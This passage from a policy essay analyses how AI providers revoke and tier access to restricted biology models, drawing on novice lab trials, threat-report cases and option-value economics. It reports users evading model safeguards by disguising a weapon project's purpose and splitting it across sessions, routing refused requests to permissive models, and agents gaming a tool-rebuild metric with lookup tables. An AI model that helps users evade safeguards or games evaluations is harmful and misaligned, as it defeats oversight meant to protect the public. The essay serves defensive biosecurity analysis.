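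OpenAI says that it suspends an individual user in this way only after human review and warnings. Warnings are fair to people who made a mistake and could explain it, but a warning before the hold gives a malicious user a reason to hurry. At the highest tiers, it makes more sense to impose the hold first and invite the user to explain immediately afterwards.

It is harder to decide whether one provider should tell others about a hold. Without notice, the user can continue elsewhere, but sharing a weak suspicion can cut an innocent scientist off from every tool at once. A reasonable compromise would be to share holds only for the most dangerous capabilities, in notices that expire soon. Recipients would block those capabilities and leave the user's ordinary account open.

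### Time limits by tier and reason

Some reasons for revocation tell a provider much more about the user than others. Let $f$ be the share of users revoked for a given reason who are malicious and still lack the decisive output, and let $c$ be how many times faster than normal they work. To keep the added risk per revoked user under one point, propagation must satisfy

$$f\left(1 - e^{-chP}\right) \le 0.01$$

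Applying this formula to three imaginary tiers gives the limits below. A malicious user would need 100 days on average to obtain a decisive output at the low tier, ten days at the middle tier and one hour at the top tier.

| Reason for revocation | Low tier | Middle tier | Top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapsed paperwork or security settings ($f$ below 1%) | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Suspected misuse ($f$ = 10%) | 10.5 days | 25 hours | 6 minutes |
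| Confirmed misuse, user unaware ($f$ = 100%) | 24 hours | 2.4 hours | 36 seconds |
| Confirmed misuse, user warned and five times as fast | 4.8 hours | 29 minutes | 7 seconds |

Revocation for an administrative lapse can take any length of time to propagate without adding a full percentage point of risk, if fewer than one in a hundred of the affected users is malicious. People can lose individual access to Daybreak because they have switched off a security setting or no longer have a suitable hardware key, which is poor evidence of bad intent. A provider can give these users notice and time to fix the problem. For a top tier where a single successful misuse could be catastrophic, the provider might still want to keep the added risk far below one point, and then even a lapse would need prompt action.

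A user who changes jobs usually has a known last day. If the issuer puts that date in the credential beforehand, every provider can refuse the user on time without a revocation notice.

A stolen key should be treated like confirmed misuse, since whoever is using it has no right to, even if they have no interest in biology. Blocking a key by mistake also does little harm, because the provider can give the real customer a new one the same day. Providers should therefore block a key on much weaker evidence than they would need to exclude a person.

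The tiers may differ in how much a user loses when removed, as well as in how fast they can work. SiliconANGLE reports that on OpenAI's test of advanced cybersecurity requests, the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, Daybreak Blue 2% and the specialised model in Daybreak Red 95%. On that test, a delay in removing a malicious user from Red would have mattered a great deal, but a delay in removing them from Blue would have mattered little if they still had the public model, which did almost as well.

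Tokens that last 24 hours are just short enough for confirmed misuse at the low tier, and one-hour tokens are short enough for the middle tier, but only if the user has no warning that access will be revoked. At the top tier, even a notice that arrives in 15 minutes is too slow for suspected misuse. Either every provider would have to check the credential before each answer, or the credential would have to open that tier at only one provider.

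## What revocation still prevents

The argument from irreversibility assumes that some outputs are enough on their own to cause serious harm, which is its most contestable premise. The opposing view is that having a protocol does not guarantee a result, because experiments often fail for reasons the written steps do not mention, and a user who has lost access can no longer ask the model what went wrong.

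### Skill that documents leave out

This view comes from studies of weapons programmes that long predate today's AI models. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons designers rely on judgement they learn from practice and one another. If every designer stopped work and trained no successors, much of that judgement would disappear, and later designers would have to redevelop it even if they had the old documents. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley similarly traced many of the difficulties of past bioweapons programmes to the problems of passing on such skills and managing the people who had them. Khan, who took centrifuge designs home and still went back to former colleagues for more, fits this account.

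In biology, tacit knowledge includes skills such as recognising by eye when a reaction has reached the right point. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) also counts knowledge that is easy to state but that protocol writers leave out. Anthropic points out that a website cannot help in real time when somebody gets stuck in an unfamiliar process, whereas a sufficiently advanced model may be able to. An answer saved from a model has the same limitation as the website, because it may list common problems but cannot respond to a photograph of a new failed experiment.

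### How much of the uplift revocation removes

Let $q_0$ be a user's chance of success with only the internet, $q_c$ the chance with continuing access to the model, and $q_s$ the chance with only the outputs saved before revocation. Refusing the user from the start prevents $q_c - q_0$, and revocation prevents $q_c - q_s$. The share of the uplift that revocation removes is therefore

$$\frac{q_c - q_s}{q_c - q_0}$$

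Revocation removes none of the uplift if the saved outputs are as good as continuing access, and it works as well as an initial refusal if they are worthless without the model. If the chances were 5% without any access ($q_0$), 20% with continuing access ($q_c$) and 8% with only the saved outputs ($q_s$), revocation would remove 12 of the 15 percentage points of uplift, or 80%.

A modest difference in success rate at each stage of a project can become a large difference over the whole project. Suppose a project has five stages, and the user completes each one 80% of the time with the model's help but 50% of the time with saved outputs alone. These assumed rates illustrate how the number of remaining stages matters.

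| Stages finished when access ends | Chance of finishing with continuing access | Chance with saved outputs only | Reduction from revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 3% | 30 points |
| 1 | 41% | 6% | 35 points |
| 2 | 51% | 13% | 39 points |
| 3 | 64% | 25% | 39 points |
| 4 | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | None |

Revocation lowers a user's chance of success most when the user is about halfway through a project. At the start, most users would fail anyway, and near the end there is little left to disrupt. Even when only one stage remains, though, revocation cuts the chance of success by 30 percentage points, so closing the account can still help when a provider discovers a project late.

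### Trials with novices

The best evidence on how much a model helps in a real laboratory comes from a randomised trial that Active Site, a non-profit, ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 76 of them internet access without AI, and the other 77 internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble parts of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

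Few people finished the three core tasks, only four of the 77 in the AI group (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded, about six days sooner, compared with 55% of the internet group, though the difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 smaller steps across the tasks, and the AI group had a higher success rate on 21 of them.

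Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimate that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32 (95% range 0.69 to 2.35). The internet group's success rate was 6.6%, so the rate with AI would be about 8.7%, with a range of 4.6% to 15.5%. Revoking access on the first day would then prevent about two successes per hundred novices, and probably no more than nine.

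This result complicates the arguments both for and against revocation. About 95% of the novices with AI failed to complete the core tasks despite having a model to consult for eight weeks, so a saved protocol would presumably not have been enough for them either. But if the model helped so little, losing access to it would also have made little difference. YouTube, which participants in both groups rated as more helpful than any single model, would still be available after revocation.

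The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Forecasters had also expected more success. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts for the core tasks were 12% without AI and 27% with it.

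A researcher who helped run the trial, writing for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, warns that such trials measure participants' skill with AI as well as the models' abilities. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped a model explain the failure. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for one of the core tasks. Both problems may have shrunk since. AI companies launched four new frontier models during the trial alone, and the researcher wants a new trial roughly every six months.

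The same generation of models helped novices far more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and a little more than three times as high, at over 17%, with AI. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate because they report an odds ratio. On a test of virology troubleshooting, the AI users scored 28%, compared with 5% for the other novices and 22% for experts without AI.

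On most tasks in this study, the AI users' scores rose as they worked, while those of the internet group barely changed, so taking the model away early would probably have lowered the AI users' final scores. On a long virology design task, however, everybody received the key published paper at the start, and AI made no clear difference (53% with it and 58% without). Once people have the right document, a model may add little to what they can do in a written task. This is only weak support for the view that saved text can be enough without continuing help from a model, because Zhang and colleagues accidentally left out part of the task's instructions and models sometimes refused to help with it.

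The AI developer Reflection reports a newer but much smaller trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Twenty participants had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, using only the model they were assigned, either an early version of Reflection's Beam or Moonshot's Kimi K3. One participant's result was far from the rest, and Reflection concludes only that neither model gives novices material uplift. Comparing two models is weak evidence for this, because both could be more helpful than an internet search. The trial involved no laboratory work, but Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models.

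None of these trials took the model away partway through a task, so they compare $q_c$ with $q_0$, or one model with another, and do not measure $q_s$. A better test of revocation would add a third group to the laboratory trial. This group would use AI for four weeks, then continue with only the internet and whatever they had saved. If they did as well as the group that had AI throughout, saved outputs would be enough for that kind of work. The original trial cost $1.9 million, which a company or government that relies on revocation could afford.

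### Trained users and laboratory robots

Most people with credentials for restricted biology are trained scientists, so trials with novices provide little evidence about them. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares suggest in their 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, that specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, because they already have the basic competence. Someone from a neighbouring field may gain more, since a model can fill gaps in their knowledge.

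For a specialist, $q_s$ may therefore be close to $q_c$. Someone with years of experience can often work out from a saved design why an experiment failed, so revocation would slow them down more than stop them. Still, even specialists may lose a useful adviser. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model scored 43.8% on the virology test that Zhang and colleagues used, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own areas.

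Some researchers, cited by Chan and colleagues, think the importance of tacit knowledge is exaggerated. They report that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with only eight participants and fairly basic protocols. The participants with Claude did no better than those with only the internet, but everyone did surprisingly well. Hong and colleagues were also surprised by how many novices learned to grow cells without AI, since experts had expected the task to depend on skills that people usually learn from a mentor. If hands-on skills are easier to learn than experts thought, a saved protocol is more useful. But very few of Hong's participants completed the whole core sequence, which suggests that these skills are still a serious obstacle when a project needs several of them.

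Laboratory robots could also weaken the obstacle. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which a robot followed scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high and assembled DNA with the expected sequences. A robot's script contains the movements that a person would otherwise have to practise, and the user keeps it when access ends. The user would still need a robot, the right materials and some way of correcting the script when it fails. Chan and colleagues also note that no published study has confirmed in the laboratory that a new human pathogen designed by AI works.

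### The Yemen-based weapons group

A case in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report shows both the value and the limit of cutting off an adviser. It concerns conventional weapons, not biology. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen, which it calls GTG-87001, working on three rocket and missile programmes. The group used Claude in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software. It ran several copies of Claude at once and gave them different jobs, such as research, writing code and reviewing it. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests, but the group got others through by hiding what the software was for and splitting the work across sessions.

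The group test-fired a guided rocket, and the test seems to have failed. Within hours, its members were back asking Claude why.

The group evidently thought the software it already had was not enough. If Anthropic had closed its accounts before the test, the group would have had to find the fault without Claude. Anthropic does not give the dates of the test or the bans in its summary of the case, so it is unclear how much help the group received in between. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a weapon.

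By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that works offline and needs neither Claude nor commercial engineering software. The group can probably still use it to try out changes before another test, but it cannot replace Claude for discussing a failure or suggesting explanations nobody has thought of. A group working in biology would probably get less from such a toolkit, because a living organism is much harder to simulate reliably than a rocket's flight.

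The group also had resources that many AI users lack. Anthropic says the people in its weapons development cases already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. They were much closer to the trained users above than to Hong's novices, yet they still went back to the model quickly when something failed.

### Other models and rebuilt tools

Losing access to one model matters less to a user who has another. In a different case from the same report, a Chinese defence researcher used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences, and connected it to a second model running on an internal network. Anthropic could ban the researcher from Claude but had no control over the second model. The platform behind the chikungunya case sent biology requests to more permissive models when Claude was likely to refuse.

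An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, is a particularly durable substitute for a restricted one. Revocation delays a user who has such a substitute only until open-weight models match the restricted model. If they match it a year after its release, and the provider revokes access four months after release, the user waits about eight months. That delay may be useful if it gives authorities time to investigate or laboratories time to prepare a vaccine. Revocation causes no delay if the user only needs help that an open-weight model can already give.

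Good substitutes also make it less useful to refuse someone access in the first place. They raise $q_0$ as well as $q_s$, because a user who never had access to the restricted model can download the same alternative. If the alternative were equally good, neither vetting nor revocation would prevent anything. Substitutes are therefore a reason to doubt access restrictions in general, but they don't favor vetting over revocation.

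Many specialised biology tools are already beyond any provider's control. A survey cited by Chan and colleagues counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. It examined 57 of the most advanced, and 61.5% of those it classified as potentially dangerous were fully open source. Even when developers leave dangerous data out of an open model's training, others can add it back. The developers of Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, but other researchers later trained the model further on data from 110 such viruses and recovered a modest ability of the kind the developers had tried to withhold.

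AI agents can sometimes rebuild closed tools from published descriptions, so keeping a tool closed may not keep it out of reach. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black) warns that such agents could help people get around safeguards by modifying biological tools or building harmful ones. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested how well agents can rebuild tools. Four coding agents were given the training data for three tools and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing each one. The agents had no internet access and 12 hours on a single graphics processor. Each made three attempts at every tool under both conditions, 72 attempts in all.

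The table gives each agent's average score with the full paper, as a percentage of the original tool's score on one chosen measure. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 are open-weight models.

| Tool | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-source tool that designs molecules | 100.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences | 109.5% | 90.5% | 92.0% | 76.7% |
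| RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures | 22.8% | 99.6%, by copying known structures | 0% | 18.2% |

All four agents matched the closed-source tool, at an average cost of about $13 per attempt in computing and model fees. The open-weight agents did as well as the others on this tool, and one of them, Kimi K3, slightly outscored GPT-5.6 Sol on ProteinMPNN. A user who lost access to every hosted assistant could still have used Kimi K3 to rebuild these functions.

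The scores overstate how good the rebuilt tools are. For the closed-source tool, the score was the share of generated molecules that were chemically valid, which can be high even if none of them is useful. Muthupandiyan and colleagues attribute scores above 100% to agents optimising for the chosen measure, not to better tools. In 17 of 24 attempts to rebuild ProteinMPNN, they also found signs that the agent remembered details of the published work from its training.

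None of the agents clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three models. GPT-5.6 Sol returned known protein structures from a lookup table instead of building a tool that could generate new ones. The time limit may have contributed, because the original training code also scored zero after 12 hours. More time or computing power might have changed the result.

The agents also started with the training data, which a revoked user might not have. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding a tool's code does not ensure control over what it can do, and that controls on data deserve more attention. The restricted environments that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for hazardous pathogen data would help, since a paper is much less useful to an agent that has no data to train the tool on. Models can also refuse the task, as Claude Fable 5 did when Muthupandiyan and colleagues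 tried to include it.

A user can start rebuilding a restricted tool before losing access to it. A scientist with a credential could have a hosted agent build a private copy of one of the tool's functions, and would keep the copy after both the agent and tool accounts had closed.

### Reviewing the logs

After revoking access, a provider may be able to learn from its logs what the user obtained. A reviewer would look for complete designs and protocols, and for any experimental results the user had reported, then work out which stage the project had reached. A user who was still asking how to begin needs a different response from one who had just reported a successful test.

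Questions in the logs can be as informative as the answers. Anthropic learned from the Yemen-based group's request for an explanation that a test had taken place and had apparently failed. In the air defence case, Anthropic counted how often the researcher mentioned particular weapons systems in the recovered conversations, but it cautions that these counts show the researcher's focus, not what they had achieved. Logs from one provider also don't record what the user did with another model, on paper or in the laboratory.

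If the review shows that several users obtained the same kind of dangerous answer, the provider can change its filters before anyone else obtains one. METR's post similarly argues that a developer can tighten the safeguards on a closed model after a trial shows they are too weak, but that this does not work for a release that cannot be undone.

### Warning other people

A provider can warn people who have the power to search a laboratory or seize a sample, which it lacks itself. Anthropic says that governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have historically pieced together evidence of weapons work from recovered hardware and public sources. A model provider may learn of a project earlier, while it still consists of questions and files. In the weapons cases, Anthropic shared information with public and private partners.

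The employer of a vetted scientist may be the most useful party to warn. Within a day, a university can lock a freezer, suspend access to a laboratory and ask colleagues what the person has been working on. If the institution itself may be involved, as in the chikungunya project at a military research institute, the provider should go to the authorities first. The provider should also include its evidence and any doubts in the warning, so that the recipient can judge whether talking to the scientist would be enough.

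### Screening DNA orders

Many biological designs are harmless until someone turns them into physical DNA, which is why Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point. Companies that make DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and refuse suspicious ones. The order may come weeks after the model's answer, so a warning can still arrive in time even if access was revoked too late to stop the extraction.

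Synthesis companies have often screened orders for similarity to known hazards, but AI can design sequences that have the same function and look quite different. Log review could help, because a provider that knows which sequence it gave a user could ask synthesis companies to look for that sequence as well as the usual ones. It could also give them the user's name, where the law allows. The list of sequences would itself be dangerous, so the provider would have to limit who receives it and how.

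A determined user could change the sequence, order through a colleague or buy from a company that does not screen. Benchtop machines that make DNA in the user's own laboratory are also becoming more common. In tests described by Chan and colleagues, AI agents did better than the median human expert at evading screening. A warning about a customer may therefore be more useful than one about a sequence, because a company can examine all of that customer's orders, whatever their sequences.

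### When the provider keeps no record

These responses depend heavily on knowing what the user received. Under zero data retention, a provider keeps no record of the content of requests and answers. It might still know who held the account and when they used it, and a classifier could still block a request as it arrived. But if the provider later learned from a colleague or the police that a user was dangerous, it could not find out which designs or protocols they had obtained. It could give DNA companies a name at most, and it could tell a university that someone had used a restricted model, but not whether there was anything to look for in the laboratory.

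Short retention causes a milder version of the same problem. If a provider keeps records for 30 days and discovers misuse 45 days after it began, the records from the first 15 days are gone, and they may have included the decisive answer.

Customers have good reasons to want providers to keep no records of their use. A drug company's unpublished designs may be worth a great deal, and a provider that stores them is a target for thieves. Customers could instead hold the records themselves, as in Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. This works reasonably well when the suspect is one employee and the employer is willing to help, but badly when the employer is the suspect, because it then has a reason to delete the records. For the most dangerous capabilities, an independent custodian could hold encrypted records and release them only during an investigation, which would protect commercial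 secrets without leaving the evidence in the customer's hands.

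## Why irreversible loss favours granting access in steps

If a provider gives access to the wrong person, it can close the account, study the logs and warn others, but the user keeps any design they have already obtained. Refusing the right person is easier to correct because the provider can grant access later, though the user will have lost time. Economists have studied lopsided choices like this since the 1970s, mostly in connection with forests, roads and pollution.

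### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land when its value if left alone is not yet known. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, asked whether to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis replaces each uncertain future value with its average and picks the option with the better total. If better information is on its way, a planner who does this will choose the irreversible option too often, even with no particular dislike of risk.

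OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a forest that a planner can clear for farming now, keep forever, or keep for one period and then reconsider. The table uses the OECD's values for the last two choices. To complete the example, suppose that the forest is equally likely to prove valuable or not, and that clearing it now is worth 200.

| Choice | If the forest proves valuable | If it does not | Average |
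|---|---|---|---|
| Clear it now | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Keep it for ever | 320 | 60 | 190 |
| Wait, then choose | 320 | 140 | 230 |

A planner who compares only the first two rows will clear the forest. Waiting is worth 30 more than clearing it now, because the planner can then keep the forest if it turns out to be valuable and clear it otherwise. Economists call this gain the quasi-option value.

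Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, apply the same reasoning to pollution. If we control pollution and then learn that the lake was never in danger, we can start polluting again, but if we let the pollution continue and it ruins the lake, controlling it later won't help. Access to a scientific model has the same asymmetry, because we can grant access later if we withhold it now, but revoking it won't recall the knowledge users have already gained.

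Fisher and Hanemann also show how to measure the advantage of restraint as the value of future information to someone who has held back, minus its value to someone who has not. Suppose a provider learns that a user is dangerous. This information is worth most while the user is still at the lower tier. It is worth less once they have reached the top tier, but it still has some value because revocation can deprive them of further troubleshooting. If revocation could undo everything, the information would be worth the same in both cases, and the provider would lose nothing by starting everyone at the top.

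In Fisher and Hanemann's model, information arrives with time or from separate research, whatever the planner decides. A provider, however, learns about a user mainly by giving them some access and watching how they use it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical paper on regulating dangerous technologies, allows for learning both by doing and by waiting. Learning by doing is risky because the technology is irreversible, while waiting delays benefits that people want sooner. A lower access tier lets a provider learn by doing while putting less at risk.

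However, a trial period is useful only if its result can change what happens next. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, makes this point about pilot projects and adds that not every decision made in stages is a real option. A provider that promotes every user after 30 days, whatever they have done, delays wider access without using anything it learns from the trial.

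### A two-period comparison

The following comparison is an original illustration with assumed figures. In the first period, a provider either gives every vetted user a broad credential or starts them all at a harmless lower tier. In the second period, the provider that started with the lower tier promotes everyone except the users it found reason to refuse while they were on that tier.

Let $q$ be the share of users who are ill-intentioned, $m$ the chance that one of them succeeds before the provider revokes a broad credential, and $H$ the resulting harm. The chance $m$ depends on delays in detection and propagation. Let $d$ be the chance that the lower tier exposes an ill-intentioned user first, and $C$ the average loss per user from delay and wrongful refusals.

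A broad credential causes expected harm of $qmH$ per user. With steps, a share $d$ of the ill-intentioned users never reach the top tier, so the expected harm is $q(1-d)mH$. Steps therefore save $qdmH$ per user, and they pay when

$$H > \frac{C}{q\,d\,m}$$

Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 is ill-intentioned, $d$ is 0.3, $m$ is 0.6 and the cost $C$ is $6,000. That cost could consist of ten days' delay at $500 a day, plus a 1% chance of a wrongful refusal that costs the user $100,000. Granting access in steps is then worthwhile when the harm exceeds about $333 million. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, that is about 33 deaths, far fewer than a serious epidemic would cause.

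For every 10,000 users, granting access in steps costs $60 million and prevents an average of 0.18 successful attacks. It also treats many people unfairly, because with a 1% rate of wrongful refusal, the provider turns away about 333 innocent users for each ill-intentioned one it exposes.

The threshold is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| What changes | Steps pay when harm exceeds |
|---|---|
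| Nothing | $333 million |
| 1 user in 1,000 is ill-intentioned | $33 million |
| 1 user in 100,000 is ill-intentioned | $3.3 billion |
| The lower tier exposes only 5% of them | $2 billion |
| Only 10% succeed before revocation | $2 billion |
| Steps cost $600 per user | $33 million |

Faster revocation weakens the case for steps because it lowers $m$. A provider that could always revoke access in time would not need steps. If a user can obtain an output within hours of getting access, $m$ is close to 1 and steps are worth the most, provided that the lower tier exposes at least some misusers.

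Steps can also make it worthwhile to grant access that a provider would otherwise have to refuse. If the harm is $10 billion, the expected cost per user is $600,000 with a broad credential and $426,000 with steps. If the user's research is worth $500,000, the provider should refuse a broad credential but can justify access in steps. If the research is worth only $100,000, the provider should not open the top tier to that user either way.

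These sums include everyone's losses, but a company may consider mainly its own. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) treats research as irreversible, because people who have learned to build a bomb will always know how, and considers firms that bear only a fraction of the harm they cause to others. A provider that bore a tenth of the harm and the whole of $C$ would find steps worthwhile only if the harm exceeded $3.3 billion. It might therefore choose broad credentials in many cases where steps would be better for society.

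### The patient adversary

An ill-intentioned user who knows how the system works can stick to ordinary questions at the lower tier and wait for promotion. Against such users, $d$ falls to zero and the saving $qdmH$ disappears, however large the harm. The provider still bears the loss $C$ from the delay, so granting access in steps is worse than granting a broad credential by that full amount.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that the value of keeping an option open cannot exceed the value of the information the decision-maker will receive. OECD likewise notes that delay has no benefit if it cannot resolve the uncertainty. A lower access tier does not help distinguish honest users from dishonest ones if dishonest users who are patient can pass it just as easily.

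Even when the lower tier exposes 30% of ill-intentioned users, good conduct there is weak evidence of good intentions. In the example above, the share of ill-intentioned users falls only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 14,000 among those promoted, and those who remain are the more careful ones, so the provider would be wrong to relax much. If it watches promoted users less closely and an ill-intentioned user's chance of success rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the average number of successful attacks per 10,000 initial users is 0.63, slightly more than the 0.6 expected with broad credentials.

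A lower tier might reveal nothing because some users are patient, and because others, perhaps including Khan, form a harmful plan only after they gain access.

Granting access in steps also helps even when it exposes no one. Most users never need the highest tier, so a system based on need never gives it to them. Someone who steals an ordinary laboratory's API key gets only the tier that laboratory uses. The same limit applies to a legitimate user who later turns malicious and has no credible reason to ask for a higher tier.

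Let $r$ be the chance that an ill-intentioned user never reaches the top tier because they cannot show a need for it. The saving becomes

$$q\,m\,H\,[\,r + (1-r)\,d\,]$$

If $d$ is zero and $r$ is 0.2, granting access in steps is worthwhile when the harm exceeds $500 million. The cost is probably lower too, since people who never request the top tier don't have to wait for it. If only one user in ten requests it, and the others bear no cost, the average cost per user falls from $6,000 to $600 and the threshold falls to $50 million. Limiting access by need could therefore be worthwhile even if the provider learned nothing about users from the lower tier.

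A truly patient adversary will also prepare a convincing need, perhaps by working in a relevant field for years. Both $r$ and $d$ are then zero, and granting access in steps only postpones the harm. The delay still has some value if the provider uses it to learn about something other than the user's conduct, such as how dangerous the top tier is. Laboratory trials may produce results on this in the meantime. Such learning is a reason to open a new capability to a few people first, but it does not help the provider choose them.

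### When the prospect of learning favours more access now

The rule that uncertainty and irreversibility call for caution has exceptions, but Epstein (1980) proved in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* that it holds for all-or-nothing choices. Expecting better information never makes the irreversible option more attractive, because the information is useful only to someone who can still choose. He also found that a planner deciding how much farmland to pave over should pave less now the more they expect to learn.

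Epstein got a different result for a saver who spreads their wealth over three periods. Before making the second decision, the saver learns something about the return on the next investment. This is a reason to save more at first, because money already spent cannot earn that return. But the saver will also invest more wisely later, so they have less need to worry about the future and a reason to spend more now. In his model, which effect is stronger depends on $\alpha$, a measure of risk aversion. The prospect of learning increases saving if $\alpha$ is below 1, reduces it if $\alpha$ is above 1, and makes no difference if $\alpha$ is exactly 1.

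In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) reply that such exceptions are rare. In Epstein's model, $\alpha$ sets both the saver's attitude to risk and their willingness to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. When Narain and colleagues separated the two in simulations, the prospect of learning reduced saving only when the saver was unwilling to make that trade, whatever their attitude to risk. Caution is still right if benefits in different periods are added together, as they are in most cost-benefit analysis.

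Epstein's objection does not affect the two-period comparison, which treats access as an all-or-nothing choice for each user and adds up gains and losses over time. The objection could matter to a provider deciding how many people to admit to a tier this year, or how much detail the tier should offer. During an epidemic, extra research next year is a poor substitute for research this month. In that case, a provider that expects much better monitoring next year might reasonably admit more people now, because it needs to hold back less as a precaution.

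It can also be hard to tell which choice is the flexible one. Narain and colleagues discuss a firm that must buy its machinery before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. If workers can easily replace machines, buying few machines leaves the firm the most room to adjust its output; otherwise, buying many does. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, caution is right if information becomes more valuable as the decision-maker has more flexibility.

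A low tier passes this test for an unknown user asking for a dangerous design, but it may fail for an epidemic response team. A team that has never used the top tier might need weeks to learn to work with it, so information about a new virus would be worth more to a team that already had access.

### Losses from delayed research

Delay can also cause irreversible losses. If a medicine arrives six months late, it cannot help the people who died in those months, and a biodefence team that misses the start of an outbreak may never get another chance to contain it.

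Environmental economists face the same difficulty with climate policy. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, contrasts the risk of permanent damage from emitting too much with the risk of spending heavily on pollution controls that turn out to be unnecessary, when the money cannot be recovered. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, explains that the first risk favours acting early and the second favours waiting. He cites earlier work by Kolstad in which faster learning calls for lower initial emissions if society can recover the cost of the policy. If society cannot recover all of that cost, faster learning could call for either lower or higher initial emissions.

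Pindyck's own model shows how strongly uncertainty can count against a restriction. In the simplest version, society makes a permanent cut in emissions at a cost it cannot recover. Let $\theta_0$ be the level of damage per unit of pollution at which ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend the cut. Society should wait until the damage reaches

$$\theta^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma - 1}\,\theta_0$$

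where $\gamma$ is a number above 1 that falls as the future becomes more uncertain. If $\gamma$ is 3, the damage has to be 1.5 times as high as the ordinary test requires, and if $\gamma$ is 1.5, three times as high.

A provider could not simply apply this multiplier to tiers. Pindyck's policy commits society to its whole cost at once, but a provider that finds its tiers too strict can relax them the next month. The research time already lost cannot be recovered and belongs in $C$ at its full value, but the provider has not committed itself to losing more. Delay counts against granting access in steps in the way Pindyck describes only when it removes a later opportunity, as when an outbreak spreads beyond control while the team that might have stopped it waits for approval.

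Even without a multiplier, rare but very large losses can change the result. Let $w$ be the share of users whose projects would suffer such a loss from delay, and $B$ its size. Steps then pay when

$$H > \frac{C + wB}{q\,d\,m}$$

Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 is working on a medicine or a defence against an epidemic, and that delaying each of these projects would cause a loss of $1 billion. This adds $100,000 to the average cost per user and raises the threshold from $333 million to about $5.9 billion. Urgent projects and ill-intentioned users are equally rare in this example, but delay harms every urgent project, while steps stop only 18% of ill-intentioned users from succeeding. The harm from an attack must therefore be more than five times the loss from a delayed project to justify steps.

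An estimated loss of $1 billion is probably far too high for most medical research. A month's delay in access to a model does not always delay the medicine by a month, since laboratory work and clinical trials take years and the team can do other work while it waits. The objection is much stronger when an epidemic is already spreading. If the provider can recognise urgent projects and admit those teams at once, $wB$ falls almost to zero for everybody else, although a patient adversary might then pretend to have an urgent project.

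There is little evidence on how much the chance to learn is worth in practice, even for environmental decisions. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but ordinary questions, such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world, mattered considerably more. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, however, the implied cost of giving up the chance to learn more before deciding was over 75% of what people would pay for the cleanup.

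The ordinary questions will probably matter most for AI providers too. Lowering $q$ from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 multiplies the threshold by a hundred, and nobody knows the true value of $q$ for vetted biologists. A provider could roughly estimate $d$ by asking testers to pose as ill-intentioned users, some careless and some patient, and counting how many the lower tier exposes.

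## How tiered, incremental access works and where it fails

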